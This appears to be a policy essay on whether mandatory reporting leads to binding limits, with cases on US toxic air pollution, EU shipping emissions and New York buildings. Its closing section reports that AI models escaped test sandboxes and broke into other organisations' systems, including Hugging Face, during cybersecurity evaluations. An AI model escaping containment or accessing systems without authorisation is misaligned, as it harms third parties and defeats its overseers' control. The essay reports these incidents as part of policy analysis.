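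Reporting also makes it easier to add a limit later, because it creates the equipment and expertise that a limit requires. Companies install meters and train staff, outside verifiers learn which errors to look for, and the regulator learns which sites exist and which figures to distrust.

Some companies may even support a binding limit. Suppose one company has already cut its factory's emissions to 60 tonnes a year while a rival's factory emits 100. A limit of 70 tonnes costs the cleaner company nothing and may cost its rival millions, so the cleaner company has a commercial reason to support it. It may still oppose the limit if it expects legislators to tighten it to 50 tonnes later.

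Climate policy researchers call such a progression "sequencing". In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) define a "ratcheting-up sequence" as a series of policies in which an early policy removes an obstacle to a stricter one. They sort the obstacles into four groups: high costs, opposition from established interests, weak institutions, and free riding, in which one place's strict rules push polluters to another.

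In their model, the tightest obstacle determines how strict a policy can be. For example, a government might want to charge for carbon when industry would tolerate €40 a tonne, voters would tolerate €30, and the emissions data are too poor to enforce more than €10. The highest workable charge would be €10. Good reporting could raise it to €30, but no further, because voters would then be the tightest obstacle. If the data had been good enough for a €35 charge from the start, better reporting would not have raised the charge, because voters would already have limited it to €30.

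Reporting mainly helps to overcome weak institutions. The policy sequences that Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) find most promising, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, began with financial support for clean technology. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for years ahead, which created manufacturers and investors who defended the policy against the big utilities. The paper describes a similar pattern in California and the EU, where early support built interest groups and lowered costs before governments put a price on carbon. A reporting law pays almost nobody apart from consultants and auditors, so we should expect it to create fewer allies than a subsidy does.

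The pattern is common. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found sequences leading towards carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But a consistent order could also arise because governments do the easy things first. Nor does an early step necessarily mean a later one can be smaller. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a simulation of the United States, found that a strategy starting with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later.

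Pahle and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. To claim that one policy led to a more stringent one, a researcher must identify the obstacle to the more stringent policy, explain how the earlier policy helped remove it, and show that the more stringent policy passed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously.

### Toxic air pollution before 1990

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had already required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them. In twenty years the agency listed eight and issued standards for certain sources of seven of them. Garrett and Winner (1992) give two main reasons for this in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*.

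Many observers thought toxic emissions mostly affected people inside the factories, whom workplace rules already protected. The law also required an "ample margin of safety". EPA had found no risk-free dose of chemicals that cause cancer, so some environmental groups read the law as requiring zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. A court later ruled that EPA did not have to require zero emissions, but that it must first decide what level was safe without considering cost, and the argument over what counted as safe continued.

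The inventory could help correct the belief that the problem was small, but it could do little to settle what "safe" meant, because it showed the weight of each release and not the risk to anyone's health.

### How Congress used the first figures

From early on, supporters of the inventory wanted it to lead to limits. While Congress was still debating the Clean Air Act, the journalist Cristine Russell reported that Senator Frank Lautenberg and others hoped the data would "galvanize congressional action" on toxic air pollution. Campaigners planned to use the data to build grassroots support for tougher laws.

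Legislators had the inventory data before EPA published it nationally in June 1989. The 1989 index to the Congressional Record, on GovInfo, lists a bill called the Toxics Release Prevention Act and a fact sheet on the 25 chemicals emitted in the largest amounts, which entered the record on 18 April. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the data on 10 May, according to EPA's list of hearings.

The figures then became part of the official case for the law. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites the inventory's total of more than 2.7 billion pounds a year as evidence that toxic air pollution is widespread. On 19 April 1990, about a month before the House debated its bill, EPA also released a summary of the 1988 data, which put emissions to air at 2.43 billion pounds, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990).

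Garrett and Winner go further and say that the first inventory publicised the true extent of these emissions and increased public pressure to regulate them. They were lawyers writing two years later, and they cite no poll or vote count to support this. But the inventory did change the debate, because industry representatives could no longer call Waxman's 1985 estimate paranoid once their own members had reported far more.

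### What the amendments required

Congress listed 189 substances and groups of substances in the law, which took most of the choice of pollutants away from EPA. It also changed the basis for limits from what was safe to what the cleanest plants already achieved, which engineers could determine.

EPA had to divide polluters into categories by type of operation and set a standard for each. For existing plants, the standard had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. If the best six plants in a category of 50 captured 95 percent of a solvent on average and the other 44 captured 60 percent, the standard had to require at least 95 percent. A new plant had to match the best-performing similar plant. EPA could demand more than these minimums after considering cost.

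The law gave EPA two years to issue standards for at least 40 categories and ten years to finish the rest. Existing plants then had at most three years to comply. Within eight years of each standard, EPA had to consider whether the remaining risk required stricter limits.

This design depends on knowing how well the best plants perform. The inventory was a poor source for that because it recorded pounds for a whole factory, often estimated, while the new standards applied to particular operations within it. It was much more useful for showing the size of the harm than for supplying a baseline.

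### Would the air-toxics rules have passed anyway?

Much of the momentum came from sources other than the inventory. George Bush had promised a new clean-air law in the 1988 presidential campaign, before any national figures existed. His administration announced its plan on 12 June 1989, according to EPA's chronology, and the plan covered acid rain and urban smog as well as toxic emissions. EPA's *Overview* of the amendments says the plan built on proposals members of Congress had made in the 1980s. In his *Statement on Signing the Bill Amending the Clean Air Act*, Bush (1990) credited his own proposal with breaking a "13-year legislative logjam". He had reason to claim credit, but the long-stalled legislation did start moving once the White House backed it.

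EPA reports that the House passed its bill by 401 votes to 21 and the Senate by 89 to 11. These margins were too wide for the inventory to have decided the outcome by changing a few votes. But the votes covered the whole package, so they don't show whether the section on toxic emissions would have passed as easily alone. EPA had also regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years, which was a strong reason to rewrite that section even without new data.

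The inventory does fairly well on the first two parts of the test that Pahle and colleagues propose. Doubt about the size of the problem had been an obstacle, and the inventory's figures removed much of that doubt. There isn't enough evidence to show that it meets the third part. Congress would probably have passed some rules on toxic air pollution in 1990 anyway. The inventory plausibly made them broader and harder for industry to resist, but nobody has shown which provisions would have been missing without it.

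### Planning duties in the states

Congress did not limit toxic releases to land and water in the same way. The Pollution Prevention Act, also passed in 1990, required factories to also report what they had done to create less waste, and it gave states money to advise factories. EPA asked companies to voluntarily cut 17 high-priority chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Grayson (1992) says in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* that the inventory's data were instrumental in efforts like this.

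Companies met the target a year early, but the new air law covered all 17 chemicals, so they had good reason to expect compulsory limits. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) reports that studies disagree about whether the voluntary programme itself achieved anything.

Fourteen states adopted a measure between reporting and limits. They required each factory to study how it used toxic chemicals and write its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Massachusetts required plans for reducing the *use* of toxic chemicals. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, manufacturers had managed to keep use out of the federal inventory, which covers only releases and waste.

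Coglianese and Nash suggest in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that a company may need a law to make it look for savings, because looking takes time and money and the expected saving may be too small to justify a manager's attention. Once a law forces the search, the manager has already spent the time and money and may as well act on any savings found.

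Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing those in states that had adopted planning duties with those in states that had not. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash report that their reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable plants. For scale, the long-running plants in one of Bui's samples released about 252,000 pounds a year on average, though a few very large polluters raise that average.

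This is some of the better evidence in the field because it has a comparison group, which studies of the inventory lack. But it still relies on what factories reported. If planning made plants more likely to fall below the reporting thresholds, as some did in Massachusetts, part of the 60,000 pounds could reflect missing reports.

The effect of a planning duty also depends on which projects factories choose. Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, examined 334,000 projects that factories carried out between 1991 and 2012 to create less waste. They compared each targeted chemical with others at the same factory, and with the same chemical at other factories in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect and better stock control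 had no detectable effect, though a factory could meet a planning duty with either.

### How long the effect lasts

The planning laws date from the early 1990s and Bennear's analysis was complete by about 2005, so it covers little more than their first decade. It can't show whether plants keep finding savings or run out of easy ones.

Research on a wider group of state programmes gives reason for doubt. These programmes offered factories advice, training and grants, and sometimes charged fees or fined those that failed to report. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that the programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 percent. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier paper by Bui (2011), found a cut of about 24 percent in states that acted before 1990. In states that acted later, it found a cut of only 5 percent,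 an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The later programmes may have had less effect because advice had already spread from the early states to factories elsewhere.

The earlier paper also estimates that the federal Pollution Prevention Act cut releases by 65 to 76 percent. I would disregard that figure because the calculation counts every year from 1990 on as "after the act" and has only two years of data from before it. Anything else that changed around 1990, including the new air law, could have contributed to the result. The later paper instead measures federal grants to each state and finds much smaller effects, about 1 to 1.5 percent for every $100,000 in grants.

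In the states that acted early, training programmes had a large effect at first, but it faded. Bui suggests that factories had responded partly to avoid stricter rules, and that their response may have weakened because no such rules arrived apart from the 1990 amendments.

Fines for failing to report worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. In the earlier paper, fees were associated with higher reported releases, perhaps because factories thought someone was now checking and stopped understating their releases. A limit enforced with the same unverifiable figures would have had the same problem.

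Planning duties seem rarely to have become binding limits. Even the states' numerical goals for toxic releases carried no penalties, according to Bui. In the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan say that state agencies used inventory data in drafting legislation and that some states required factories to cut emissions. They do not trace any of those requirements to a planning law.

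There is still a good argument for planning as a middle step. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, argue that planning is likely to be cheaper than other kinds of regulation when companies differ a lot, when the risk is hard to measure or its extent is uncertain, and when the regulator would need a great deal of information to write detailed rules. These conditions fit the stage when reports have revealed a harm but nobody yet knows where to set the limit. They also help explain why recent AI laws rely on companies' own safety plans.

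But Coglianese and Nash don't think planning can replace limits. They summarise a discussion in which many experts thought that the biggest environmental gains needed large investments, and that a plan alone would not persuade a company to make them.

### Ships in the European Union

Shipping comes closer to a planned sequence from reporting to limits. In June 2013 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a strategy to measure ships' emissions, then set targets for reducing them, and then introduce further policies such as a carbon price. Governments had been negotiating global limits at the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, and the EU hoped its data would help those talks progress.

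The EU passed the law for the measuring step in April 2015. Ships over 5,000 gross tonnes (a measure of volume) that called at European ports had to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions from January 2018. Companies filed their first yearly reports in 2019, after outside verifiers checked them, and the EU published the figures for each ship.

In 2023 the EU added shipping to its emissions trading scheme, with effect from January 2024. The scheme covers all emissions on voyages between European ports and half of those on voyages to or from ports elsewhere. Shipping companies needed allowances for 40 percent of covered emissions for 2024, rising to 70 percent for 2025 and 100 percent from 2026. If a ship emits 10,000 tonnes a year sailing between Rotterdam and New York, the scheme covers 5,000 tonnes, so its owner needed 2,000 allowances for 2024 and needs 5,000 for 2026.

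The EU used the ships' reports to set figures in two laws. To make room for ships in the scheme, it raised the overall cap by 78.4 million allowances, which it calculated from the emissions that ships had reported for 2018 and 2019. Another law, which has applied since 2025, limits the greenhouse gases that ships may emit for each unit of energy they use. Its baseline is the fleet's average for 2020, which also comes from the reports. Without the reports, both laws would have needed estimates that shipowners could dispute.

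The EU had planned the carbon price from the beginning, but the 2015 law required only monitoring and reporting. Supporters of the carbon price had to win a separate vote eight years later. They had an advantage that most campaigners lack, because the trading scheme already covered other industries and the EU only needed to extend an existing limit.

Ships can also avoid a regional rule more easily than factories can. A container ship from Asia could stop just outside the EU so that only the short last leg of its voyage counted. The EU therefore listed certain nearby transhipment ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco, and a stop at a listed port does not end a voyage under the rule. This prevents some of the free riding that Pahle and colleagues describe, though a new port outside the list could bring it back.

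### Buildings in New York City

New York's sequence was much less orderly. In 2009 Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed requiring owners of large buildings to measure their energy use, have the buildings audited, and make improvements that would soon pay for themselves. Owners objected to the cost of the improvements, and the mayor dropped most of that requirement but kept the reporting and the audits.

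Local Law 84, passed that December, made owners of buildings larger than 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) report their energy and water use each year. Private owners first reported in 2011, and the city then began publishing the results. The law contained no limit on energy or emissions and no date for setting one.

The city had given up a requirement to act and kept a requirement to report, which in 2012 could reasonably have been called displacement. But pressure for limits returned. In 2014 Mayor Bill de Blasio published a plan to turn to binding standards if voluntary cuts fell short. In 2016 the city extended reporting to buildings of more than 25,000 square feet.

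In April 2019 the city council passed Local Law 97, which caps greenhouse-gas emissions from most buildings above that size. The caps depend on a building's floor area and use. They took effect in 2024 and tighten in 2030. An owner can face a penalty of up to $268 a year for each tonne over the cap.

Eight years of reports had shown the city how much energy similar buildings used, so it could set early caps that only the worst performers would miss. When the law passed, roughly a fifth of the buildings were above the 2024 caps and about three-quarters were above the 2030 caps. Most owners therefore had little to lose at first, which probably made the law easier to pass. The law's passage is weaker evidence that reporting created allies, because owners who didn't object to the caps did not necessarily campaign for them.

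The energy reports made the caps easier to design, but the city's promise to cut its total emissions by 80 percent by 2050 better explains why the council wanted them. Buildings produced about two-thirds of those emissions, so the city could not have kept its promise without reducing emissions from buildings.

### Conditions the cases share

| | First reports | Limit passed | Limit in force | Was a limit planned when reporting began? |
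|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic air pollution, United States | Published 1989 | 1990 | In stages after 1990 | Some supporters hoped for one, but the reporting law did not provide for it |
| Ships, European Union | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | Yes, in the Commission's strategy, but not in the reporting law |
| Large buildings, New York City | 2011 | 2019 | 2024 | No; the mayor had just dropped most compulsory improvements |

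In all three cases, the reports covered nearly every large polluter and described harm that the polluter controlled. Legislators could make more use of the published figures the closer they were to what the law would limit. Ships reported tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU charged for those same tonnes. New York could calculate a building's emissions from its energy use by multiplying the amount of each fuel by a standard factor. The toxic chemical reports gave figures in pounds, which were further from what the 1990 standards regulated, so EPA needed other information to write those standards.

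Legislators could also see that compliance was possible, because some factories already captured most of their solvents and most buildings already met the first caps. Polluters could not easily avoid the limits, since a building cannot move and a ship that serves Europe has to dock somewhere nearby. In each case, a regulator already had power over the same polluters.

The other condition these cases share is that a political leader or governing body wanted limits for its own reasons. Bush had made a campaign promise, the EU had climate targets and a working carbon market, and New York had promised its 80 percent cut. Without such backing, good data may not be enough. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers many sites that EPA already regulates, but Congress has never followed it with a cap.

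All three cases ended in a limit, so we can't use them to estimate how often these conditions lead to one. They do suggest that a reporting law does little to commit anyone to adopting a limit. None of the three laws included a limit that would take effect later, so supporters had to win a second political fight each time, which took between one and eight years from the first published or filed reports.

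## How reporting can take the place of binding rules

A company that fears a limit may accept a reporting law, or publish voluntarily, hoping to satisfy the people who would otherwise demand the limit. If this makes the limit less likely, the result is displacement. Even in the three cases that ended in limits, supporters had to win a second political fight after reporting began. When displacement occurs, winning a reporting law makes the second fight harder.

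### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose reporting costs a company $5 million and a limit on its emissions would cost it $100 million. Without reporting, the company expects a 40 percent chance of a limit, which gives an expected cost of $40 million. If reporting reassures legislators enough to cut that chance to 30 percent, the company's total expected cost falls to $35 million, even though its conduct hasn't changed.

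Reporting can also backfire. If the figures reveal serious harm, legislators may become more likely to impose a limit:

| | Chance of a limit | Expected cost of the limit | Cost of reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 40% | $40m | $0 | $40m |
| Reporting reassures legislators | 30% | $30m | $5m | $35m |
| Reporting reveals serious harm | 55% | $55m | $5m | $60m |

The company has to decide whether to volunteer the figures before it knows how people will react. If it sees a one-in-five risk that the figures will cause alarm, the average chance of a limit is 35 percent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 55), and volunteering leaves the company no better or worse off. It gains by volunteering only if it thinks the risk of alarm is below one in five.

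A company that suspects its figures are bad therefore has reason to stay silent if it can. If it does publish something, it can describe its environmental policies, which is less likely to alarm people than a count of tonnes released. The Toxics Release Inventory did not let manufacturers choose what to report.

### Doing just enough to prevent a rule

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, present a model in which companies cut pollution voluntarily so that consumers won't seek a binding rule. Organising to seek a rule takes time and money, so if companies cut pollution enough, consumers no longer find it worth the effort.

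For example, suppose a strict rule would be worth $100 million to the residents of a polluted valley, and they could win it with a campaign costing $60 million. They would campaign and end up $40 million better off. But if the factories first make voluntary cuts worth $45 million to the residents, a rule would add only $55 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The residents then don't campaign, and they end up $45 million better off, $5 million more than if they had campaigned and won.

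Displacement can therefore benefit the public. However, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and they depend on companies making a genuine effort. In the valley, the residents gave up their campaign because the air was cleaner. A report that changed nobody's conduct would not give them that reason to stop, although they might still stop if they overestimated what the report would achieve.

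Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies reduced their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat. This suggests that companies respond to the threat, but it does not show that their response prevented any rules. Members of these groups may also have put pressure on companies directly.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, study companies that offer information instead of better conduct. Two firms compete for an investor's money. Each decides how accurate its reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to always right. A regulator acting for the investor can require full accuracy, but introducing and enforcing the rule costs money. The regulator therefore acts only if

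value of full disclosure − value of what the firms already disclose > cost of the rule

If full disclosure would be worth $10 million more to investors than no disclosure and the rule would cost $4 million, the firms can prevent the rule by volunteering information worth $6 million. If the rule cost only $1 million, they would have to volunteer $9 million worth. In the model, firms disclose just enough to prevent the rule when investments are high-risk. When investments are less risky, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses little, and investors can end up better off than under the rule.

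Such an uneven arrangement is hard to organise because one firm benefits more than the other. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that this may be why self-regulation often fails. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, warned hedge funds that they could regulate themselves or have the government do it. The funds did not become transparent enough, and both the United States and the EU later regulated them. When the SEC threatened new rules in the early 1990s, companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities, but not enough, and more rules followed in 1996.

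In this model, the regulator threatens to require fuller disclosure, not to restrict what companies do. The model therefore explains how a thin report can take the place of a thorough one. A thin report might take the place of a limit on conduct in the same way, but the model does not cover that case.

### Do weak measures reduce support for strong ones?

Displacement also depends on how voters and officials react. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with 2,374 people connected to the Audubon Society (an American bird-conservation group), 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition, 1,708 members of the public and 923 government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. They then read that companies had voluntarily promised something weaker, such as not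 fishing in 20 or 40 percent of the tuna's waters, and answered again.

If every company in the industry joined, support in the Audubon group fell by about 20 points on a 100-point scale for a demanding promise and about 14 for a modest one, according to the study's *Supporting Information*. Among officials, support fell by about 12 and 9 points, respectively. The public also became less supportive, but did not distinguish between modest and demanding promises.

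Support for a rule usually fell by a few points when half the companies joined. In a second sample of 608 officials, it fell by roughly 13 points when all companies joined, 8 when 95 percent did, and 5 when three-quarters did. A voluntary scheme can therefore be much less effective at preventing a rule if even a few companies refuse to join.

The survey's design may exaggerate this difference, because each person judged both wide and narrow participation and could compare them. In an analysis of only the first scenario officials saw on their first issue, support fell by 9 points if all companies joined and by 4 if half did.

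One of the six issues comes close to comparing disclosure with a limit. Participants considered a ban on genetically modified food, then learned that companies would label it voluntarily. But the headline results pool this issue with others in which companies promised to change their conduct, so they do not isolate the effect of labelling. Participants also learned only that labels would appear, not how much of their food would carry one, so the experiment captures the reassurance disclosure can give but not any alarm the published facts might cause.

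Similar evidence comes from research on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler pointed out that the only source cited for the idea that nudges crowd out stronger policies was a newspaper opinion piece. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein then tested the idea in six experiments, reported in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

In the first, 201 participants imagined themselves as policymakers. When a carbon tax of $40 a tonne was the only option, 70 percent chose it. When they could also sign households up for renewable electricity by default, with a right to opt out, only 55 percent chose the tax, even though they could have chosen both. In a repeat with 800 people, the drops were about 8 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

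A further experiment with 802 people found a larger effect. Adding the energy nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, but adding a nudge to save for retirement left it almost unchanged at 44 percent. This suggests that participants treated the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax, and did not simply dislike choosing two policies.

People with policy training showed the effect too. Among 641 graduates of a public-policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 percent supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 59 percent did when they considered the nudge first.

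Better information restored support for the tax. In the last experiment, 70 percent of participants supported the tax when asked about it first and 60 percent when asked about the nudge first. Support rose to 72 percent when the researchers explained that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, and to 73 percent when they explained that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 percent throughout. Campaigners for reporting could likewise say from the start that reporting won't be enough, probably without losing support for it.

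### From survey answers to legislation

These participants did not have to bargain with colleagues, face lobbyists or win re-election. They also answered within minutes of learning about the weaker measure, whereas New York's building caps passed nearly ten years after its reporting law. Malhotra and colleagues did survey officials, but only 9 percent of those invited to the first survey completed it, and about three-quarters of those who did worked in local government. We cannot infer from their answers how a national legislature would vote.

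Some evidence suggests that regulators ease off when companies volunteer. Innes and Sam (2008) studied an EPA programme that asked companies to cut 17 toxic chemicals voluntarily, which more than 1,200 companies joined. Regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny, and the prospect of this reward encouraged companies to join. But this evidence concerns how closely regulators watched individual companies, not whether legislators passed new rules, and the companies had promised to cut pollution as well as report it.

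### Using up a campaign's leverage

A reporting law may use up the pressure needed to pass binding limits, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind about them. Public anger after a scandal fades, and legislators have limited time. Once a reporting law passes, legislators can tell voters they have acted, and supporters who wanted only transparency may leave the campaign. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts, predicts that companies will regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, which matter most when harm builds up over time.

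Suppose a scandal gives campaigners one good opportunity. They have a 20 percent chance of winning a binding limit if they ask for one now, and a 90 percent chance of winning a reporting law if they ask for that instead. Starting with reporting makes a limit more likely only if the chance that a reporting law later leads to a limit is above about 22 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.90). Nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

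Disclosure may, however, have been all that campaigners could get. If demanding a limit immediately had a 2 percent chance of success, starting with reporting would be better as long as it led to a limit more than 2 percent of the time. CDP's founders thought they were in this position when they gave up asking investors to demand emissions cuts. Reporting may also improve conduct without any limit. The argument about leverage is therefore strongest just after a disaster, when campaigners could win a limit, and weakest when legislators have shown no interest in one.

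### Disclosure rules that grow and then collapse

A campaign that wins only disclosure rules may later lose them. *Political Pressures and the Evolution of Disclosure Regulation* (Bertomeu and Magee, 2014) models financial-reporting rules and predicts that they can grow slowly for a long time, then suddenly shrink.

In the model, managers want a high share price and know whether their company's news is good or bad. Companies with very good news may publish it voluntarily, so the rules target bad news. A standard-setter proposes how much companies must reveal. If too many managers object, politicians take over and choose the most popular alternative.

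Each small extension of a disclosure rule mainly upsets the companies it newly covers. Companies that are still allowed to stay silent benefit, because investors no longer suspect them of having the worst news. A standard-setter can therefore expand the rule in small steps, but this stops working once the rule covers most companies.

Suppose a rule requires the 60 companies with the worst news, out of 100, to disclose it, while the other 40 stay silent. Exempting 5 of the 60 would help those 5 but hurt the 40, because investors would know that slightly worse companies had joined the silent group. Exempting 50 could help all 50 while still hurting only the 40. A large exemption can therefore win majority support even when a small one has little. Afterwards, the rule can start expanding again.

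In the model, such cycles occur only if the standard-setter wants a high level of disclosure and managers can easily block its proposals. If the standard-setter instead aims for the highest average share price, the rules settle at a stable level.

The EU's climate-reporting law followed a similar course when legislators extended it to tens of thousands of companies and then exempted most of them. This only weakly supports the model, because companies complained about costs and competitiveness, and any strong backlash could cause a sudden retreat. The model also concerns share prices, while climate reporting has other purposes. But the model does identify a risk for campaigners who plan to seek a limit later, because extending a reporting duty to more companies improves the data but also gives more companies a reason to want it repealed.

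### Signs of displacement

To tell displacement from slow escalation, an observer can look at what companies, legislators and regulators have done since the reporting law passed:

| Where to look | Suggests slow escalation | Suggests displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger proposals made before the reporting law | Legislators keep reintroducing them | Sponsors drop them and give the reporting law as the reason |
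| Companies that oppose a limit | They fight the reporting law too | They support it and argue that it makes a limit unnecessary |
| The text of the law | It sets a date for reviewing whether limits are needed | It stops states or cities from setting stricter rules |
| The published data | They become more precise and closer to what a limit would require | They become vaguer or cover fewer companies |
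| Reaction to bad results | Hearings and bills to restrict the conduct | Calls for better reports only |
| The regulator | It checks the figures and penalises false ones | It relaxes its scrutiny of companies that report |

The most direct evidence is what happened to earlier proposals for binding rules. But sponsors may blame the reporting law for the failure of a bill that never had enough votes, so it helps to know how much support the bill had beforehand. A clause in a reporting law that overrides stricter local rules is easier to interpret, because it blocks those rules whatever its supporters intended.

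A company's support for reporting does not by itself show that the company is trying to avoid binding limits. Anthropic, for example, backed a transparency standard for AI and later called for binding rules. Support is more suspicious if the company cites its reports when it opposes a limit. The business groups that sued over the SEC's climate rule, by contrast, evidently did not see reporting as an easy way to avoid binding limits.

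The signs of whether reporting will displace binding rules or lead to them can change over time. In 2009, New York's reporting law looked like displacement because the mayor had just dropped most of the compulsory building improvements. But the 2014 plan for binding standards and the 2016 extension of reporting to smaller buildings both pointed towards escalation, more than two years before the caps passed.

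Companies have filed reports under the American conflict-minerals rule for twelve years. In that time the reporting duty has weakened, and Congress has not restricted the trade. This is evidence that reporting took the place of binding limits only if a stronger American proposal had a realistic chance in 2010 and lost support because of the reporting law. Otherwise, reporting did not lead to limits, but it did not prevent them either.

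## Whether AI safety frameworks and system cards change developers' conduct

AI developers began publishing reports on their own risks about two years before any law required it. Like companies' answers to CDP, these early reports were voluntary, and each developer chose most of what to measure. Researchers cannot use difference-in-differences because there is no group of similar developers that publish nothing. The evidence on performance change comes mostly from what a few companies did in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed reports.

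### What the documents contain

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a "roadmap" of Anthropic's own safety goals and the rules for its Risk Reports, including who reviews them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it uses test results and internal records to make a case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

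Anthropic's latest system card covers Claude Mythos 5.2. The company released the model on 9 November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, a version with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card section by section, covering help with biological weapons, hacking ability, safeguards against misuse, honesty, attempts to escape from test environments, and signs of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

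Safety frameworks and system cards mix measured results, descriptions of process and promises of restraint. The Mythos 5.2 card includes a rough measurement from a biological test, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold for helping to develop new weapons came from a process. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it.

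| Kind of statement | Example | Who could act on it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The share of test runs in which a model left its test environment | Business customers, rival developers, researchers | Buy another model, or look for the same fault in their own |
| Description of process | An internal group reviews the safeguards and company leaders decide | Employees, outside reviewers, legislators | Report a breach, ask for records, or write the process into law |
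| Promise to hold back | The company will not release a model until its safeguards are good enough | Employees, journalists, legislators | Publicise a broken promise, resign, or make the promise enforceable |

Customers can influence a developer most directly, but they may reward capabilities that also create risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. A company that wants to fix its software will see that as a reason to buy the model, though the same skill would help an attacker. The people whose systems a model breaks into may not be customers, in which case they can't put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

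Among the readers of safety disclosures, rival developers have responded most visibly. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published this nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure had clearly changed what Anthropic did, although the immediate change was in looking for harm and not yet in preventing it.

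### Promises to stop or delay

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was slightly softer than its reputation, since it described the levels as "implicitly" requiring a pause in training.

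A developer can weaken a promise like this without changing the wording about a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). This made the standard easier to meet in time and a pause less likely.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Time reported that month that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April Anthropic added a sentence to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can.

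Anthropic mostly offered reporting in exchange. Version 3.0 introduced the roadmap and the Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) presented as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Later changes strengthened the reporting. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

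This reversed the disclosure-first sequence, since Anthropic moved from a self-imposed limit towards reporting. Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old promise, but employees and journalists lost a fairly clear standard to hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, describes outsiders who concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, including some who now trust no developer's promises.

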